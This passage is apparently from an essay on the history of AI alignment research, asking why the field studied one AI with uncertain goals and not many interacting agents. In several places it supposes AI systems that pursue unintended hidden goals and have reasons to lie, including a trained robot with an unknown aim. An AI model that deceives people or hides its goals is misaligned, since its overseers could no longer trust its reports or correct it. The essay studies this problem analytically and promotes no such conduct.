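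The work of the 1990s shows that many-agent problems were not too hard to study. Zlotkin and Rosenschein could prove theorems about lying, and Shoham and Tennenholtz could prove theorems about traffic, because they took each machine's goals as given. Assistance games left the robot unsure of the goal but allowed only one human and one robot. When more people were added, they had reasons to mislead the robot. The difficulty of studying many agents and uncertain goals together explains why researchers simplified the problem, but not why the alignment field kept the uncertainty and gave up the many agents.

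The choice makes sense for anyone who fears that an AI will pursue goals that nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Christiano both had that fear, though Yudkowsky expected one dominant AI and Christiano expected many. Earlier researchers on multi-agent systems did not have it, because they could read a machine's goals in its code. The alignment field may therefore have differed from this earlier work more in its distrust of the machine's goals than in its forecast of how many machines would matter.

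Commercial products have influenced whether researchers study one AI or many. Palmtop schedulers and the computers of rival telephone companies made it natural for Zlotkin and Rosenschein to study many machines, and chat assistants later made it natural to study one user with one AI. By 2025, companies had published standards that let agents use tools and contact one another, which Tomašev and colleagues saw as an important step towards patchwork AGI. Products can therefore explain much of the interest in groups of agents in 2025, but they explain the agendas of 2020 less well, because few companies were selling AI agents then.

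If Critch was right about industry, companies would have paid for robustness and preference learning under any forecast. The forecast could matter more for work with no obvious customer, such as how an AI should combine the wishes of people who disagree, or how two powerful AIs could avoid a preventive war. Few people worked on the long-term risks of AI in 2014, so if a dozen of them had expected a different future, that could have changed which of these problems received attention. Hanson's proposals to study law and property had been available since the 2008 debate, and the theory of negotiating machines was already 20 years old.

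Such a change would probably have raised questions about commitment and bargaining earlier, but the questions about a single AI would have remained. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's weighted coin removes the reason to lie only for a robot whose aim is to drive as little as possible. If training has given Ana's robot some other aim, nobody can design a rule that removes its reason to lie until they know what that aim is.
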